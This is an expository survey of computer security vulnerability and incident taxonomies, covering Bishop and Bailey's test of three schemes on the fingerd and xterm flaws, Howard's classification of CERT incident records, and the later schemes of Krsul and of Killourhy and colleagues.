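Finger was a service for looking up information about the users of another machine. A client program sent a name of at most 512 characters to a server program called fingerd, which replied with the information. Fingerd did not check the name's length. It stored the name on the stack, the area of memory where a running program keeps its temporary data, close to the address where the program would continue after reading the name.

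Bishop describes an attack that sends fingerd 536 characters. The first 512 contain a small program that starts a command interpreter, padded to fill the space. The last 24 overflow into neighbouring memory and replace the return address with the program's address. When fingerd finishes reading, it runs the program, and the attacker has a command interpreter on the machine. The Internet worm of 1988 made this flaw famous, and the same mistake later turned up in web browsers and some versions of sendmail.

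| Level | Point of view | Protection Analysis | RISOS | Aslam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | fingerd | 2, improper validation | 1, incomplete parameter validation | 3a5, boundary condition |
| Implementation | Attacker's program | 4, improper choice of operand or operation | 6, violable prohibition or limit | 3a5, boundary condition |
| Implementation | Operating system | 1b, improper isolation of implementation detail | 5, inadequate identification, authentication or authorization | 2, environment fault |
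| Return address as an object | fingerd | 2, improper validation | 5, inadequate identification, authentication or authorization | none |
| Return address as an object | Operating system | 1c, improper change | 4, asynchronous validation or inadequate serialization | none |
| Highest | Operating system | 1a, improper choice of initial protection domain | 5, inadequate identification, authentication or authorization | none |

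Here fingerd's side is the natural one, and from that side Protection Analysis puts the flaw in the same class at both levels where that side appears. The program did not check the length, or did not check that what it was about to execute was a program. From the operating system's side, a user wrote into fingerd's space and ran data as instructions. Aslam's scheme classifies the flaw from this side as an environment fault, because the attack depends on a machine that keeps return addresses on a stack.

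Together, the two flaws fit eight of the nine Protection Analysis classes and six of the seven RISOS classes. The remaining Protection Analysis class, improper naming, arguably fits too, since the xterm attack consists of making one name refer to two files.

Some of these readings are weaker than others. Bishop concedes that the highest-level reading of the fingerd flaw isn't valid at the implementation level, where the design of the machine requires the return address to be on the stack and the hardware can't protect single words of memory. The attacker's readings are also weak, because the attacker's program has no flaw and does exactly what its writer wanted. Calling its over-long name an "improper operand" describes the attack more than the flaw. Even without the rows for the attacker and those above the implementation level, xterm and the operating system have different classes for the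 log-file flaw under all three schemes, and fingerd and the operating system have different classes for the long name.

Two examples are enough to refute a claim that every flaw belongs in exactly one class, but they don't show how often the problem arises. Bishop and Bailey also worked out the alternative classifications themselves, so their test shows that the schemes permit several answers, not that two analysts working separately would give different ones.

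### Why both flaws have several classes

None of the schemes specifies whose point of view the classifier should take, and the class names imply different ones. "Incomplete parameter validation" describes a check that a program left out, while "violable prohibition or limit" describes a boundary that somebody was able to cross. Both describe the same event when a program fails to check the size of its input and an attacker sends too much, yet RISOS lists them as two of seven alternatives.

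The level of abstraction is not fixed either. Bishop notes that no set of levels is common to all systems. The operating system THE has six and PSOS has fifteen, so we can say that one description is more abstract than another, but not that both are at level four. Ideally, he writes, a flaw would keep its class at every level and a more detailed description would only refine it, just as an animal remains a mammal when examined more closely. But the fingerd flaw changes from improper validation to improper protection as the description becomes more abstract.

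But a deeper cause is that classes presented as alternatives are often properties that one flaw can have at the same time. The xterm attack needs at least three things: superuser privileges for xterm, a gap between checking the file and opening it, and an attacker with permission to replace the file. The flaw is therefore both a race condition and a permissions problem. Bishop argues that a nearly identical flaw, a race condition that can be exploited only if untrusted users have certain permissions on files or directories, belongs in both groups. He later dropped the requirement that classes be exclusive and built a model from small conditions that can hold together.

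*Vulnerabilities Analysis* raises the same difficulty about the first division in Aslam's scheme. If a program fails because its environment is badly configured, one can say that the programmer should have made it check the environment, so the environment fault is also a coding fault. The fingerd flaw fits both classes because the attack depends on the layout of the machine's memory, and a length check in the program would have stopped it on any machine.

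Someone who had worked on CWE, MITRE's catalogue of weakness types, described the same problem in a comment on the blog post *Do Kings Play Chess on Folding Glass Stools?*. The commenter wrote that one of the biggest challenges was that most vulnerabilities are not "atomic", and gave as an example the family of flaws that includes the xterm one, in which an attacker swaps a file for a link. These flaws combine permissions, steps that should happen as one but don't, and sometimes race conditions. The post itself gives a simpler example of overlapping categories. Nobody is both a person and a penguin, but plenty of people use both a Mac and a Windows computer.

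Landwehr's scheme avoids part of the problem by classifying a flaw's origin, time and place separately. *Lecture 24* (2026), from Bishop's course at UC Davis, applies the scheme to the same two flaws. It assigns both an unambiguous time and place and leaves only the origin in doubt.

### A decision procedure that still gives several answers

Aslam's scheme should have done best in the test, because it is the only one of the three with a decision procedure. Aslam and colleagues attach a series of yes-or-no questions to each class, and a yes to any of them qualifies the fault for that class. They say the questions can be used to "distinctly classify each fault". Bishop agrees that the scheme has a decision procedure, but finds that its classifications are not unique.

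The overlap comes from the questions used to assign flaws to classes. One question for race conditions is whether someone exploits the error during a timing window between two operations, and for xterm the answer is yes. One question for access validation is whether the error comes from reading or writing a file outside the access domain of the user or process concerned. The answer is again yes, because the attacker's log ends up in a file that the attacker has no right to touch. Each question is reasonably clear on its own, but answering yes to both puts xterm in two classes that are supposed to exclude each other.

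An example that Aslam and colleagues use to illustrate their own scheme has the same problem. SunOS, a Unix system from Sun Microsystems, kept a list of trusted machines that could use its files over the network. In one version, an entry longer than 256 characters overflowed its reserved space, and any machine could then use the files. Aslam and colleagues attribute this to a missing length check. By the questions in their scheme, the flaw is both a boundary condition error, because a fixed-size data structure overflowed, and an origin validation error, because the system failed to authenticate the machine requesting access. Both classes belong to the larger class of condition validation errors, so the flaw can be classified unambiguously at that level.

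Asking the questions in a fixed order can remove the double answers. UC Davis' slides describe Aslam's procedure as a binary tree with a question at each node, where each answer determines the next branch and the last branch gives the class. Each flaw then gets only one class, but which one depends on the order of the questions. The xterm flaw falls under race conditions if the first question is about timing, and under access validation if it is about access rights. Aslam and colleagues themselves write that many such decision processes are possible.

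Bishop has become less critical of Aslam's scheme over time. In his 2026 slides, he says that it puts each vulnerability in exactly one class, but that it does not show that xterm is a race condition as well as other things. On the previous slide, he still lists three classes for xterm under the scheme, one for each point of view. The two statements are compatible if the tree gives each user one answer but gives different answers to users who start from different points of view.

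### Would a fixed point of view cure this?

Someone who wants unique classes could add a rule to always describe the flaw from the side of the flawed program and as close to the code as possible. Going by the two tables, this works, because the first row of each has one class per scheme and the other rows would no longer matter. The rule would also be easy to teach and would remove the strange readings from the attacker's side.

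Aslam and colleagues classify the xterm flaw as a synchronization error because of the gap between the check and the logging. In the first row of the xterm table, which applies Bishop and Bailey's test from xterm's side, the same flaw is an access rights validation error. Both classifications are based on the code of the same program, but they identify the mistake differently. The first treats it as leaving a gap, and the second as failing to check the right file at the moment that mattered. These are two descriptions of one missing safeguard, and a rule about points of view does not determine which class applies.

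The Protection Analysis classes have a similar problem. The UC Davis slides use xterm as their example of improper change and the mkdir flaw, which Landwehr and his colleagues had also found hard to classify, as their example of improper indivisibility. The two flaws work in almost the same way, because in both a file name refers to something else by the time of the second step. The main difference is that xterm's first step is a check, while mkdir's creates the directory. That might justify two classes, but Neumann's definitions don't clearly separate them on that basis, since improper change also covers any parameter that changes unexpectedly.

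Bishop considers a looser version of the rule, in which the classifier records a triple of classes, one for each point of view, so that the disagreement becomes information. He rejects it because the classes overlap, so it is often unclear which class should fill even one position in the triple. His own paper contains an example. When he introduces the fingerd flaw, he suggests that it may be a violable limit from the operating system's point of view. Later, when he works through the RISOS classes, he puts the operating system's view under inadequate identification, authentication or authorization and assigns the violable limit to the attacker's program. The first classification is only a tentative illustration, but he still had two plausible classes for the same flaw from the same point of view.

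A rule also needs a way to decide which program is flawed. This is easy for fingerd, but xterm's programmers could reasonably reply that the operating system should have let them check and open a file in a single step. Blaming xterm is a sensible convention for someone repairing xterm. It is less useful to someone designing a new operating system, and Bishop and Bailey wanted a taxonomy to serve designers too.

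These ambiguities would matter little to someone who only needed organized records. By 1996, Aslam and colleagues had a database of more than eighty faults, mostly from Unix systems, and reported that it had been useful for developing patterns to detect intrusions. That work may not suffer much if another laboratory would have classified a few faults differently.

It matters more for testing software, another of their aims, because they recommend different tests for different classes. For access validation errors, they suggest tests that exercise the program's conditions and the paths that follow from them. For synchronization errors, they suggest placing a trap between two operations, such as one in xterm between the permission check and the logging. The condition in xterm is correct, so a test of it alone would pass. On Bishop and Bailey's reading, the rule would put the flaw only under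 access validation, and a tester who relied on that listing could run the recommended tests and miss the flaw.

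## Howard's taxonomy and the CERT incident records

Howard's 1997 dissertation uses the records of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency set up after the Internet worm of 1988 to coordinate the response to break-ins. Howard had thousands of cases but often knew very little about each one, whereas Bishop and Bailey tested three schemes on two flaws that they understood in detail.

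CERT's staff kept these records to help victims. Until 1992 the records were mostly e-mails in order of arrival. After that, staff wrote a summary for each site that reported trouble, so a single incident could have several summaries. Howard had to use site names, staff notes and unusual phrases to work out which summaries described the same incident. For instance, one group of intruders often left a hidden way back in on network socket 87, so he could link reports that mentioned that socket.

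Howard reconstructed 4,567 incidents, dropped 268 false alarms and classified the remaining 4,299, which cover 1989 to 1995. More than 60 per cent involved only two sites, the attacker's and the victim's, but one involved more than 1,500. CERT's staff first judged where one incident ended and another began, and Howard then had to settle these boundaries himself before he could classify anything.

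### From lists to a chain

Before designing his own scheme, Howard judged the existing ones by the six characteristics. He thought lists of attack terms failed because the terms overlap and real attackers combine methods. He added that writers could not agree on definitions even for "computer virus", that a complete list would be too long to use, and that a list doesn't show how one kind of attack relates to another. Lists of broader categories have much the same problems. Cheswick and Bellovin's firewall textbook has seven categories, including "stealing passwords" and "denial-of-service". An intruder who steals a password in order to shut a machine down belongs in both, because the first describes a method and the second an outcome.

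Lists of results, such as corruption, leakage and denial, avoid mixing methods with outcomes. But secretly using another organisation's computer without slowing it down for others doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

Howard objects that nothing connects the categories in lists drawn from real cases, such as Neumann and Parker's eight types of misuse. He and Longstaff later included among these lists a scheme from Lindqvist and Jonsson's 1997 paper *How to Systematically Classify Computer Security Intrusions*. That scheme has categories for both techniques and results, partly based on Neumann and Parker's. Howard and Longstaff's complaint about missing structure seems less fair here, because separating technique from result means that an attack involving both "stealing passwords" and "denial-of-service" doesn't have to be put under only one of them.

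Howard's own scheme separates more things. It follows an attack as a process, an approach he took from the military idea of "means, ways, and ends". He defines computer security as preventing attackers from achieving objectives through unauthorized access or unauthorized use of computers and networks. The scheme is a chain with five links:

- attackers: hackers, spies, terrorists, corporate raiders, professional criminals and vandals;
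- tools: typed commands, scripts or programs, autonomous agents (such as viruses and worms), toolkits, distributed tools (which attack from many machines at once) and data taps (which pick up electromagnetic signals from equipment);
- access: a vulnerability in design, implementation or configuration gives the attacker unauthorized access or use of a running program, and through it of files or of data crossing a network;
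- results: corruption of information, disclosure of information, theft of service and denial-of-service;
- objectives: challenge or status, political gain, financial gain and damage.

An attacker has to connect all the links to succeed, so a defender can try to stop an attack by breaking any one of them. Secret use of someone else's computer now has a class, theft of service. A virus that shuts down a machine no longer has to be classified as either a virus or a denial of service, because the two terms belong to different links.

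### How much of the chain the records could fill

The records supported some links much better than others. Howard counted how many of the 4,299 incidents contained any information on each one.

| Part of the chain | Incidents with some information | Share of all incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 35 | 0.8% |
| Tools | 778 | 18.1% |
| Access, of any kind | 4,078 | 94.9% |
| Access, naming a specific vulnerability | 1,948 | 45.3% |
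| Results | 419 | 9.7% |
| Objectives | 56 | 1.3% |

Howard suggests that one likely reason for the gaps in the records is that CERT's staff needed to know how an intruder got in and how far, but could help a site without knowing who the intruder was or what they wanted. Staff also seem to have left out what they took for granted. The records mention typed commands as a tool in only three incidents, but Howard reasons that intruders must have used some tool, and that typed commands probably played a part in more than 80 per cent of incidents. Viruses appear in only five incidents, perhaps because people discussed them on a separate mailing list.

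The records lacked detail even for the well-documented link. Sendmail, the most notorious program in them, appears in 447 incidents. The keyword shows that an intruder exploited sendmail, but not whether the weakness was in its design, code or configuration. Howard writes that he generally couldn't tell, so his division of vulnerabilities into these three kinds remained largely untested.

Howard defines the classes in the attackers link by motive, but the records identify people by name, place or job. Of the 35 incidents with information about attackers, 17 mention a former employee, and he classified all of these as vandals. That is a reasonable guess about someone with a grudge, but a former employee can also steal for money. Howard concedes that a larger collection of records might raise more such questions.

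Many incidents had several entries on the same link. The 419 incidents with information on results have 718 entries between them: 290 for theft of service, 252 for disclosure, 170 for corruption and six for denial of service. Howard explains that an incident usually contains several attacks, so the category totals need not match the number of incidents. That probably explains only some of the excess. A common abuse at the time was to store pirated software on another organisation's public file server. Howard put the keyword "FTP abuse" under theft of service and "software piracy" under disclosure of information, though he notes that the two are related. One person uploading one pirated program could therefore count under both results.

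### One class for each incident

For his overall statistics, Howard needed one class per incident, and he got it by following CERT's existing practice.

| Class | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Root break-in: the intruder gained full control of at least one machine | 1,189 | 27.7% |
| Account break-in: the intruder got into an ordinary account | 1,034 | 24.1% |
| Access attempt: nobody got in | 1,618 | 37.6% |
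| Unauthorized use: disclosure of information | 219 | 5.1% |
| Unauthorized use: corruption of information | 135 | 3.1% |
| Unauthorized use: denial-of-service | 104 | 2.4% |

These do add up to 4,299. Within the first three classes, the rule is to record the highest level of access that any attack in the incident reached. If we write 0 for a failed attempt, 1 for an ordinary account and 2 for full control, and an incident contains attacks that reached levels a₁, a₂, …, aₖ, its class is

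max(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ).

A set of numbers has only one maximum, so the rule always gives one answer, no matter how many methods the intruder combined. The maximum is also a sensible measure of severity, because someone with full control of a machine can do everything an ordinary user can.

The division between access and use is not based on such an order. Howard illustrates it with two attacks. In one, an intruder gets a password, logs in, takes control of the machine and copies files. In the other, someone sends so much e-mail that the target's disk fills up and the machine stops. The intruder has no right to be on the system, while the sender is allowed to send e-mail but abuses that permission.

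Howard admits that "unauthorized access" and "unauthorized use" are not mutually exclusive, because an intruder who gets past the controls is also using the machine without permission. Longstaff had suggested "unauthorized access" and "authorized access" instead. Howard rejected this because "authorized" might suggest that what the attacker went on to do was also permitted. He kept his original pair and stipulated that unauthorized use implies authorized access. This makes the classes exclusive, but it gives "unauthorized use" a narrower meaning than its ordinary one, so anyone who knows only the names could classify a break-in either way.

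Howard's taxonomy also makes some classes depend on the attacker's purpose. When attackers falsified the source address of their data to get into a system, Howard counted unauthorized access. When they did so only to disguise where a message came from, he counted unauthorized use, with corruption of information as the result.

Howard's table does not show the growth in denial-of-service attacks because it puts each incident in only one class. It lists 104 denial-of-service incidents, but another 39 that involved denial-of-service methods were counted as break-ins. Howard found no statistically significant trend in the 104 after allowing for the growth of the Internet, but with all 143 he found a significant increase of around 50 per cent a year. He could include the other 39 only because he had kept the keywords for each incident as well as its class. Denial of service is the one kind of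 attack that he singles out as an exception to his generally reassuring findings.

### Howard's assessment of his own scheme

Near the end of the dissertation, Howard applies the six characteristics to his own work. On exclusiveness, he reports that he couldn't directly find a single class in a few cases, though he doesn't say how many. Some of his examples have clear answers. If a company destroys a rival's files, damage and financial gain both seem to be objectives, but he treats the destruction as the result and the gain as the objective.

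Howard finds no such answer for an attacker who deletes every file on a system. His working rule was that deleting a user's files is corruption of information and deleting system files, such as the password file, is denial-of-service, but this attacker has done both. Results have no natural order, so he can't pick the highest. Knowing the motive may not help either, since a dismissed employee might want both to destroy the company's records and to keep it from operating.

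On exhaustiveness, Howard says he always found a category for his data, though he had to add three during the research. He separated data crossing a network from files, and he added distributed tools and data taps, neither of which appears in the records he classified. The distributed tools category was a response to incidents that CERT recorded in 1996 and 1997. He expected attackers to keep making new categories necessary.

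The list of tools grew again almost at once. *Security Incidents on the Internet* (Howard, 1998) has eight kinds of tool where the dissertation has six. One of the additions, "information exchange", includes tricking people into revealing information. Attackers were already doing this when Howard wrote the dissertation, which reviews Cheswick and Bellovin's list, and that list has a category for it.

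Howard's success in finding a category for everything also depended on how he treated missing information. The scheme has no class called "other", but when a record didn't mention the attacker, he left that link blank, as he did for more than 99 per cent of incidents. Leaving it blank was honest, but it means the records provide little evidence on whether his six kinds of attacker are enough.

Howard could not judge whether the classes were unambiguous or the results repeatable, because only one person had classified the incidents, and only once. He suspected that some classifications were not repeatable, since people are more likely to disagree when they have less information. He recommended that response teams try the scheme, which would also show whether others found it logical enough to accept.

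Howard argues that the scheme meets the remaining criterion, usefulness, because he could not have done his analysis without it. This is only partly convincing. Most of the overall statistics rest on levels of access that CERT's staff were already recording, and there was almost no data for the two ends of the chain. The middle of the chain did contribute something. For example, password problems appear in 938 incidents, or 22 per cent, and Howard made good passwords one of the basic precautions he recommended to every user.

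Howard's general defence is that any taxonomy only approximates reality. This is a good answer for some conclusions. For example, almost nine in ten incidents were unauthorized access, and a few dozen doubtful classifications would not change that conclusion. But an approximation is easier to trust when someone has estimated its error, and Howard had no second classifier to compare himself with.

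The defence also applies to the schemes he rejected. He rejected lists of terms partly because real attacks would fall into several classes, and he concedes that his own taxonomy has the same problem. His remedy was to classify attacks one at a time and treat an incident as a group of attacks.

### One break-in in the common language

Howard and Longstaff made this separation more explicit in 1998. They start with an event, which is an action directed at a target. An attack adds a tool, a vulnerability and an unauthorized result. An incident adds attackers and objectives, and may contain any number of attacks. They wanted response teams to be able to combine their records, which was difficult while each team used its own terms.

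The scheme has eight kinds of tool, three kinds of vulnerability, eleven actions, seven targets and five results. These 34 terms allow 8 × 3 × 11 × 7 × 5 = 9,240 combinations, although Howard and Longstaff note that some pairs of action and target are unlikely or impossible. The scheme can therefore draw fine distinctions with a short vocabulary, unlike a simple list of terms.

An attack described in Howard's dissertation is a good test of the 1998 definitions. The intruder copies the target's password file with TFTP, a simple file transfer service, and runs a cracking program on it to find a user's password. The intruder then logs in as that user, runs a script that exploits another weakness to gain full control, and copies sensitive files. Applying the definitions to each step gives the following.

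| Step | Tool | Vulnerability | Action | Target | Unauthorized result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the password file | User command | Design or implementation | Copy | Data | Disclosure of information |
| Crack a password | Script or program | Configuration | Read | Data | Disclosure of information |
| Log in as the user | User command | Configuration | Authenticate | Account | Increased access |
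| Gain full control | Script or program | Implementation, if the weakness is a bug | Bypass | Account | Increased access |
| Copy the sensitive files | User command | None that is new | Copy | Data | Disclosure of information |

Most of the cells are easy to fill because the definitions are careful. For instance, copying data doesn't imply reading it, so the first two steps have different actions. Howard and Longstaff settle some questions about the level of abstraction by convention. A person who logs in is technically using a login program, but Howard and Longstaff say the target is the account because that is how people think about logging in.

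Other categories are harder to apply. Many early versions of TFTP didn't restrict which directories a stranger could copy files from. Whether this is a design or an implementation vulnerability depends on what the specification required. Landwehr and his colleagues often couldn't answer that same question when they tried to determine when a flaw was introduced.

Howard and Longstaff classify the login step in two ways. In one passage, they say that a person who gives a correct password but is pretending to be the account's owner is spoofing. In another, they say that an attacker who logs in with a stolen password is still authenticating, because the name and password are valid. Their formal definition limits spoofing to taking on the appearance of a different entity in network communications, which doesn't clearly settle which classification applies.

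The last step has no vulnerability of its own because the intruder already controls the machine and is using it. Listing the previous step's vulnerability again would count it twice in the total of exploited vulnerabilities.

It is also unclear how many attacks the table contains. By Howard and Longstaff's definition, each row could be a separate attack, because each has an unauthorized result. If the intruder wanted the files all along, there might be only one attack, with several entries in nearly every column. For the tools column, Howard and Longstaff follow a rule from Howard's dissertation and record only the highest category, which here would be "script or program". They do this because the more sophisticated tools generally contain the simpler ones: a toolkit includes scripts, and somebody has to type a command to start it. They offer no such rule for vulnerabilities or actions, and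 there is no obvious way to rank "bypass" against "copy".

Distinguishing attacks from incidents solves part of the problem. If a month of break-ins involves five methods, a response team can record each attack separately and group them, instead of assigning the whole month to one category. But the team must still decide where one attack ends and the next begins. To report how many incidents of each kind it handled, it also needs a rule for choosing among the attacks, such as the one CERT based on levels of access.

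### Response teams that allow overlap

Response teams have since been less strict about exclusiveness. In *Incident Classification / Incident Taxonomy according to eCSIRT.net*, Stikvoort (2012) adapted an existing classification that he describes as a de facto standard, and he revised his version until at least 2015. It has eleven main classes, including malicious code, intrusion attempts, intrusions, availability and fraud. He writes in the introduction that it is "not an exclusive taxonomy" and that an incident may well belong in several classes.

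The definitions show this. Phishing, where someone poses as another person or organisation to get a password, is an example of fraud, but it also fits information gathering, which includes getting information from people through lies and tricks. The break-in in the table above would count as an intrusion, and probably also as "information content security", which covers unauthorized access to information.

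Stikvoort leaves each team to decide how to handle such cases. He thinks several labels per incident are best in theory, but warns that they can muddle the statistics. If a team allows only one, somebody has to judge which class is most significant. Howard's figures show both problems. Allowing several results gave him 718 entries for 419 incidents, and allowing only one class hid 39 incidents with denial-of-service methods.

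Teams that share statistics have to classify incidents consistently with each other as well as internally. Stikvoort's classification lists more specific types, such as viruses, worms and spyware under malicious code, which the original version used as subclasses. He strongly advises organisations to exchange only the main classes and treat the rest as examples, because comparing subclasses between them would cause confusion. He doubts that subclasses are worth the extra analysis even within one team.

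He also has a practical use for the class called "other", which Howard had counted against Landwehr's scheme. If the number of incidents in it increases, he says, the team should take this as a sign that the classification needs revising. The team can then monitor whether the scheme is still exhaustive, which suits a field where attackers keep inventing methods. But if staff put new kinds of attack into the nearest familiar class instead, "other" will stay small while the scheme goes out of date.

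## Two schemes built to meet the criteria

Stikvoort let response teams decide how to handle overlapping classes, but other researchers tried to remove the overlap. Krsul (1998), in *Software Vulnerability Analysis*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, set out rules for classifying flaws and built a scheme to follow them. Killourhy, Maxion and Tan (2004), in *A defense-centric taxonomy based on attack manifestations*, sorted attacks by the traces they leave in the data that intrusion detectors read. Some flaws still fit several of Krsul's classes. The scheme by Killourhy and colleagues more plausibly meets the criteria, but it has a much narrower purpose.

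### Rules for the features

Howard's six characteristics describe good classes. Krsul started a step earlier, with the features a classifier looks at before choosing a class, such as when a flaw entered a program or what an attacker gains from it. He required four properties of each feature:

- objectivity: the classifier observes the feature in the flaw itself and does not supply it by personal judgement;
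- determinism: there is a clear procedure for finding the feature's value;
- repeatability: several people who look for the value independently agree on it;
- specificity: the value is unique and unambiguous.

Most earlier schemes failed on at least one of these criteria. Bishop's 1995 scheme, for example, recorded when a flaw entered a program. It assigned a flaw to development if the flaw was present in every version so far, and to maintenance if the flaw appeared in a later version and remained. Krsul imagined a flaw that exists only in versions 1.1 and 3.1. It fits neither definition unless the classifier reads "exists in versions" as "exists in some versions", and another classifier may not. Krsul also objected, much as Aslam had, to the split between malicious and accidental flaws in the scheme of Landwehr and his colleagues, because no procedure exists for telling the two apart.

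He also examined a scheme that sorted programming faults by the change needed to repair them. Suppose a loop runs once too often and writes past the end of a table. The programmer can enlarge the table, stop the loop one step earlier, or add a check inside it. Each repair puts the fault in a different class, so the fault can't be classified until someone chooses a repair.

Krsul's other rule was that each division in a scheme must rest on a single principle, for which he used the scholastic term *fundamentum divisionis*. A question such as "is this a race condition or a configuration problem?" breaks the rule because a flaw can be both. So does a list of threats that has "access", "copy" and "steal" as alternatives, since stealing data normally requires accessing and copying it.

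The simplest way to obey the rule is to ask one yes-or-no question at a time. A list that offers "loss of data" and "denial of service" as alternatives fails for a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite the main file of a Unix system, because both apply. Howard's results failed in the same way for the attacker who deleted every file. Krsul replaced such lists with separate questions, each answered yes, no, does not apply or unknown. This removes the forced choice, but some questions are still uninformative. One of his 22 questions about programmers' assumptions is whether the programmer falsely assumed that some constraint or property holds, and the answer is yes for almost any flaw that gets a yes on one of the other 21.

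### A tree of mistaken assumptions

Krsul's main scheme extends Aslam's and focuses on programmers' wrong assumptions about the environment in which their programs run. The resulting flaws easily survive testing, because a program works correctly when tested in the environment its programmer imagined. The scheme begins with four questions in a fixed order.

| Question | Class if the answer is yes | Share of the flaws Krsul could classify |
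|---|---|---|
| Does the flaw come from the design, for instance because the designer misunderstood the requirements or the environment? | Design | 11% |
| If not, did the programmer make a simplifying assumption about the environment, without which the flaw would not matter? | Environmental assumption | 63% |
| If not, is the flaw a programming error? | Coding fault | 18% |
| If not, did somebody install the program with the wrong settings? | Configuration error | 8% |

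More precisely, the test in the second row is whether the flaw would disappear if the programmer's assumption were true. If the classifier lacks the information to answer a question, the flaw goes into a class called "unknown".

Only the environmental class has further divisions. The classifier names the object that the assumption concerns, then the attribute of that object, and then the constraint that the programmer expected the attribute to satisfy. For example, bash, a Unix command interpreter, stored each character it read as a whole number and used −1 to mark the end of a command. The character with code 255 turned into −1 when bash stored it, so an attacker could use it to end one command and start another. If the design was sound, the answer to the design question is no. The answer to the next question is yes, because the flaw would disappear if all input were 7-bit ASCII, whose codes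 stop at 127. The object is the command-line parameters, the attribute is their content, and the constraint is "is 7-bit ASCII".

The order of the questions matters here too. Letting an ordinary character turn into an end marker is also a programming error, so a classifier who asked about those first would have called the flaw a coding fault. The same is true of many failures to check input. The 63 per cent is therefore the share of flaws that a classifier can trace to a mistaken assumption, and it would be smaller if the coding question came earlier.

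Krsul tries to classify another flaw but can't answer the first question without more information. NFS, a system for using files stored on another machine, identifies each file by a handle that is supposed to be hard to guess. Some versions of Unix mixed a special number into each handle to make guessing harder, but they also gave that number to any user who asked for a file's details, so users could work out valid handles. The fix is to return zero instead of the number to everyone except the superuser. The same code is a design flaw if the designers specified that users should receive the number, and a coding fault if they meant to keep it secret.

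Krsul and his helpers compiled a database of 210 flaws with an emphasis on completeness, but 32 per cent of those he tried to classify lacked enough detail for him to find a class. He left them out of the percentages above. He required the classifier to observe each feature in the flaw itself, which is hard to reconcile with a tree whose first question depends on what the designers intended. The next question has a related difficulty. Krsul rejected a list of causes by Longstaff because an outsider would need to know the programmer's state of mind, but a programmer who forgets to check the length of an input may not have assumed anything about it. The question works only if "assumed" means that the program is safe when the condition holds and unsafe when it doesn't.

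### Several assumptions behind one flaw

Under that reading, each class describes a condition that would have prevented the flaw. Nothing guarantees that a flaw has only one such condition. The xterm flaw, which Krsul cites from Bishop and Bailey as evidence against Aslam's scheme, fits at least three of his own classes:

- xterm relied on two operations on one file name reaching the same file;
- it relied on the name referring to an actual file and not to a link;
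- it relied on the user still having permission to write to the file when xterm opened it.

If any of these conditions had held throughout, the attack would have failed. The first two classes concern the name of a file, so they differ only at the last division of the tree. The condition about permission belongs to a separate branch, for assumptions that involve both a file and a running program. Each division uses one principle, as Krsul required, but that principle is which assumption the flaw depends on, so a flaw has a unique class only if it depends on a single assumption.

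The objects also overlap. Bazaz and Arthur point out in *On Vulnerabilities, Constraints and Assumptions* that an environment variable (a setting that a program receives when it starts) can count as an object or as an attribute of the running program. For example, the variable PATH lists the directories where the system looks for programs. If a programmer wrongly assumes that PATH will be short, the flaw fits two categories in Krsul's tree, "running program, execution path, at most x" and "environment variable, content, length at most x".

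Bazaz and Arthur still call Krsul's taxonomy one of the best, but they propose classifying the assumptions that flaws violate instead of the flaws themselves. They assign each assumption to the resource it concerns, which may be memory, input and output, or cryptography, and argue that this makes the scheme unambiguous because an assumption concerns only one resource. At least one assignment is doubtful, since they list under memory the assumption that input and output routines will not treat a user's data as formatting instructions, which arguably concerns both resources. Even if each assumption did concern only one resource, a flaw like xterm's could violate several assumptions, so the totals would count violated assumptions and not flaws.

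### What the tree is good for

Krsul's best evidence for his scheme is that he used it to predict kinds of flaws before finding examples of them. He built the tree before sorting the flaws, checked it against 90 of the 210, and then added classes by extending the ones he had. For instance, the 90 included programs that expected network data to be no longer than some limit, so he added a class for programs that expect the data to be at least a certain length. One of the remaining flaws fit this class. Bind, a program that translates internet names into addresses, went into an endless loop waiting for the rest when it received less data than it expected. Six of the added classes gained examples from the remaining flaws.

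Going from "at most" to "at least" is a short step, and Krsul may already have known the flaws in a database he had compiled. Other predicted classes stayed empty. But he named the classes before assigning any flaws to them, and at least some described real mistakes. Krsul had expected an error in which a program uses a character's code as a position in a table. The bash flaw is a particularly good case because it was a different mistake that rested on the same assumption.

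The classes also suggest repairs. Krsul proposed that a programmer could mark an assumption in the code, and the compiler would add a check for it. He thought programmers needed this help because, in his informal poll of about 50 developers and students, half did not know what checks a secure program needs, and only a tenth claimed to know and perform them. He admitted he had no experimental evidence that the compiler changes would work or that programmers would bother to mark their assumptions.

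The scheme is less helpful for counting buffer overflows. Roughly a quarter of the flaws in Krsul's percentages involve an assumption that data will not exceed a certain length, but they are spread over nine classes according to where the data come from, such as the command line, the network or a file. That division suits a programmer deciding where to put a check. Many of the classes are also very small. Of the 30 kinds of environmental assumption in his results, 17 each account for about 1 per cent of the flaws.

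Krsul defined repeatability as agreement between several people, but the chapter that presents the tree does not compare different people's classifications. The number of flaws he could not classify, the need for design documents and the several ways to read the xterm flaw suggest that people would often disagree.

### Sorting attacks by what a detector sees

Killourhy and colleagues presented their taxonomy at a 2004 conference on dependable systems. Earlier classifications of attacks mostly took the attacker's point of view. The Lincoln taxonomy, for example, has a class for attacks that give an ordinary user superuser privileges. But a defender with an intrusion detector wants to know which attacks it will miss, and knowing the attacker's goal is little help with that. Killourhy and colleagues therefore grouped attacks by the anomalies they produce in the data from a sensor, which records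 a system's activity for the detector.

A made-up example, simpler than their taxonomy, shows why this can work. A small program runs once for each request, reading the request from one file and writing an answer to another. The sensor records the program's calls to the operating system, but not the file names. In normal use, the record is always open, read, close, open, write, close. A detector learns the runs of one, two or three calls in this record and raises an alarm when a new run appears.

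| Attack | Recorded calls | Shortest run that never occurs in normal use | Runs the detector must compare to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start another program | open, read, execute | execute | 1 or more calls |
| Change the request after reading it | open, read, write, close | read, write | 2 or more calls |
| Read a private file after the request | open, read, close, open, read, close | close, open, read | 3 or more calls |
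| Read a private file instead of the request | open, read, close, open, write, close | none | no length is enough |

Let m be the length of the shortest new run in an attack's record, or infinity if there is none. Suppose the detector compares runs of k calls and the attack's record contains at least k calls. The detector catches the attack exactly when

m ≤ k.

If m is at most k, some run of k calls contains the new run and is therefore also new. If m is larger than k, every run of k calls also occurs in normal use, so the detector reports nothing unusual.

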